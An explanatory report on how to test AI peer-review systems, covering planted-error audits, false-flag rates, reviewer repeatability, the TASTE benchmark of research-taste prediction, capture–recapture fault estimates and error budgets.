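In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. Each reviewer read a clean copy of every paper and three altered copies. An altered copy normally had four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general text, ranging from subtle to blatant. Three AI judges from different companies decided whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers checked the judges on a single paper without seeing their verdicts and agreed with 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges had credited the review with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed.

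The table gives some of the results for astrophysics. "False flags" is the share of a reviewer's clear criticisms of the clean copies that turned out to be wrong. Someone has to judge each of these criticisms, because a published paper may have real errors of its own.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% |
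| GPT-5.5 | 5,946 words | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code | 5,946 words | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 2.8% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with code, computer algebra and the text of cited papers. It found only slightly more errors than GPT-5.5 with 471 words of instructions, and the difference could be due to chance. Its advantage is that it raised fewer false flags, which a test without clean copies would not have shown. GPT-5.5 with the longest instructions found slightly more errors than Skepthical on the machine-learning papers (81.1% against 76.7%), though that difference could also be due to chance.

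Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote no code to check the astrophysics papers when given one sentence of instructions, but wrote 21 scripts when given long instructions with the same model and tools. It still never opened a cited paper, although it could have, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7%. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered more of that literature. Requiring an important check is safer than only providing the tool for it.

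An organiser should record both the number of false flags and their share of all flags, because the share can rise while the number falls. On the machine-learning papers, the longest instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but they cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. The share also depends on the subject. Among the stronger reviewers, 30% of the mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. A mathematical objection raised by only one reviewer should therefore be checked by calculation before anyone acts on it.

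Skepthical cost $2.41 per review and took about 24 minutes, while single models given the same instructions averaged $0.55 and two minutes. In astrophysics, it found about 0.8 more errors per altered copy than the single models' average, so each extra error found cost about $2.40. That is far less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time, and the cost of checking the objections will usually matter more.

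### What planted errors miss

A planted error usually contradicts something else in the work, because the editor changes only one passage. Authors' own mistakes are often consistent with the rest of the work. Someone who gets a sign wrong on page four normally carries it through to the conclusion, so a critic who only looks for contradictions will miss it. Omissions are also hard to plant, and Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because it is difficult to establish a right answer for them.

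Critics may also notice that a passage has been edited without noticing the error in it. Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in machine-learning papers and asked people to read 50 of them. The readers thought 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and 8% were obviously written by AI. In a check on a smaller sample, the AI model that scored the reviews recognised only 86.8% of the contradictions that a review had correctly identified. At that rate, a reviewer that found half of the planted contradictions would appear to have found about 43%.

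A test can account for how much each fault matters. Teo and colleagues mapped how the claims and evidence in each paper support its main claims, then planted contradictions at different distances from those main claims. Reviewers found more of the contradictions close to a main claim than of those further away. An organiser who plants only errors close to main claims will therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in minor steps, which can still invalidate a proof.

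The studies above test surfacing much better than settling, because nobody defends the planted errors. An organiser can test settling by asking a capable model to argue, as the author, that the altered passage is right. The organiser can also run the reverse test by planting mistaken objections to a sound passage and counting how many the adjudicator upholds.

A test written by an AI model is unlikely to include faults that no AI model would think of. Real faults from withdrawn or corrected papers help fill this gap, provided the critics haven't already seen the correction.

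### Running the same review twice

Repeating a review with new critics can reveal errors without an answer key. If a claim is either true or false and two runs reach opposite decisions, one of them must be wrong. So if two runs disagree on 20% of claims, their error rates average at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because a process that approves every claim would produce the same decisions every time.

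NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how repeatable human reviewing is. In 2014 it had two independent committees review the same 166 papers, and in 2021 it did the same with 882. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on 35% of them (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

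These figures are a useful benchmark for an AI panel, but they aren't error rates. Accepting a paper depends on taste and on how many places the conference has, so two competent committees can differ without either making a mistake. Two panels should agree more often when they judge a specific claim, such as the claim that a step follows from the previous line.

### Claims without an answer key

Some judgments can't be tested by planting errors. Whether a research proposal is worth pursuing depends on predictions and priorities, and the closest thing to an answer key is the opinion of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict such opinions.

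An AI model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart, and a model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

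Researchers from outside that discussion made the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions of these preferences.

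The 77% also depends on careful selection of judgments. Across all first-round scores, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. An organiser who wants a reliable set of expert judgments should ask for confidence ratings after the discussion and set aside the doubtful cases, though the resulting test will be easier than the full range of disputes.

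Baig and colleagues also classified what the researchers disagreed about. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about the question or ignorance of earlier work, which a review can usually correct. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of what matters. Recording this second group as unresolved, with the assumption behind each view, is more accurate than ruling for one side.

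Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An organiser can detect this by running every comparison in both orders. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

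A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources. The schedule did allow each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the researchers or the models were right about which would succeed.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted errors measure a process in general, while *capture–recapture* is meant to estimate how many faults remain in one particular work. Biologists use the method to count fish by marking a first catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch has marks.

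Suppose one critic finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second critic found 6 of the first critic's 12, or half. If that critic finds half of all faults, the 10 on the second list must be half of the total, which is therefore 20. In general, the estimate is

first list × second list / faults in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The critics have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. Because the numbers are small, the true number could plausibly be anything from 0 to about 9.

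Now suppose the two critics have 9 faults in common. The estimate falls to 120 / 9, or about 13, and the critics have found 13 between them, so the review looks complete. That may be because there was little left to find, or because both critics notice and miss the same faults. The formula assumes that they work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, and it gives no way to check either assumption.

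The results from Zubeldia and colleagues can be used to test this method, because the number of errors is known. Of the 177 errors planted in the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 and Claude Code, with the long instructions, found 108. The correlation between their results was 0.27, which implies that both found about 87 of the same errors. The estimated total is therefore 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155. Together they found 146, so the estimate leaves 9 undiscovered, but there were actually 31. For the numerical errors alone, where the correlation was only about 0.04, the same calculation gives the correct total of 45.

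Mistaken objections that only one critic raises push the estimate up. If two of the first critic's 12 objections and two of the second's 10 are mistaken, and none of these is among the six in common, the correct estimate is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, instead of 20. Assigning critics to different pages also raises the estimate, because they will find few of the same faults however thoroughly they read. Capture–recapture therefore requires each critic to read the whole work separately, and someone to check the objections before they are counted. Even then, critics may share blind spots, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum and not to stop looking just because it is low.

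### An error budget

The rates from a planted-error test can be combined into an *error budget*, which shows where the process loses faults. With invented numbers, suppose the critics surface 58% of the faults, the process narrows 90% of those correctly, and the adjudicator upholds 80% of what is left. The share corrected is

0.58 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.42

Out of 100 faults, 42 never surface, about 6 are lost during narrowing and about 10 are wrongly dismissed. Raising the surfacing rate by one percentage point corrects another 0.72% of all faults (0.90 × 0.80), compared with 0.52% for the same increase in the adjudicator's rate and 0.46% for narrowing. Perfect surfacing would raise the share of faults corrected to 72%, compared with 52% for a perfect adjudicator and 46% for perfect narrowing.

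Surfacing won't always be the weakest stage. ProReviewer noted about 59% of the altered conclusions but reported only 27%, so adding more critics of the same kind would not have been worthwhile until its reports improved.

The budget also has to include needless changes and the time spent checking objections. Suppose the five critics in the example raise 80 mistaken objections as well as the 58 sound ones, and the adjudicator upholds 10% of the mistaken ones, causing 8 needless changes. Suppose also that each objection takes 15 minutes to check. The table compares three improvements, again with invented numbers. The first two use the earlier coverage calculation, in which a sixth critic of the same kind surfaces about one more fault and a critic with a suitable tool surfaces ten.

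| Change | Extra faults corrected | Change in needless changes | Extra checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth critic of the same kind | 0.7 | 1.6 more | 4 hours |
| A sixth critic with a suitable tool | 7.2 | 1.6 more | 6.5 hours |
| 30 minutes per objection, so that the adjudicator upholds 90% of sound objections and 5% of mistaken ones | 5.2 | 4 fewer | 34.5 hours |

If a needless change does as much harm as a missed fault, the extra critic of the same kind makes the review worse. The critic with the tool gives the largest net gain per hour. Slower checking gives the largest total net gain, 9.2 against 5.6, but takes about five times as long. It is worth the extra time when needless changes are dangerous, as they can be in software that already works.

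These estimates assume that the newly surfaced faults are as easy to narrow and uphold as the others. They may well be harder, since five critics have already missed them. If the process corrected only half of the ten, the gain would be 5 faults instead of 7.2. The organiser can check this by making the change and repeating the planted-error test with errors that nobody saw while designing the change.
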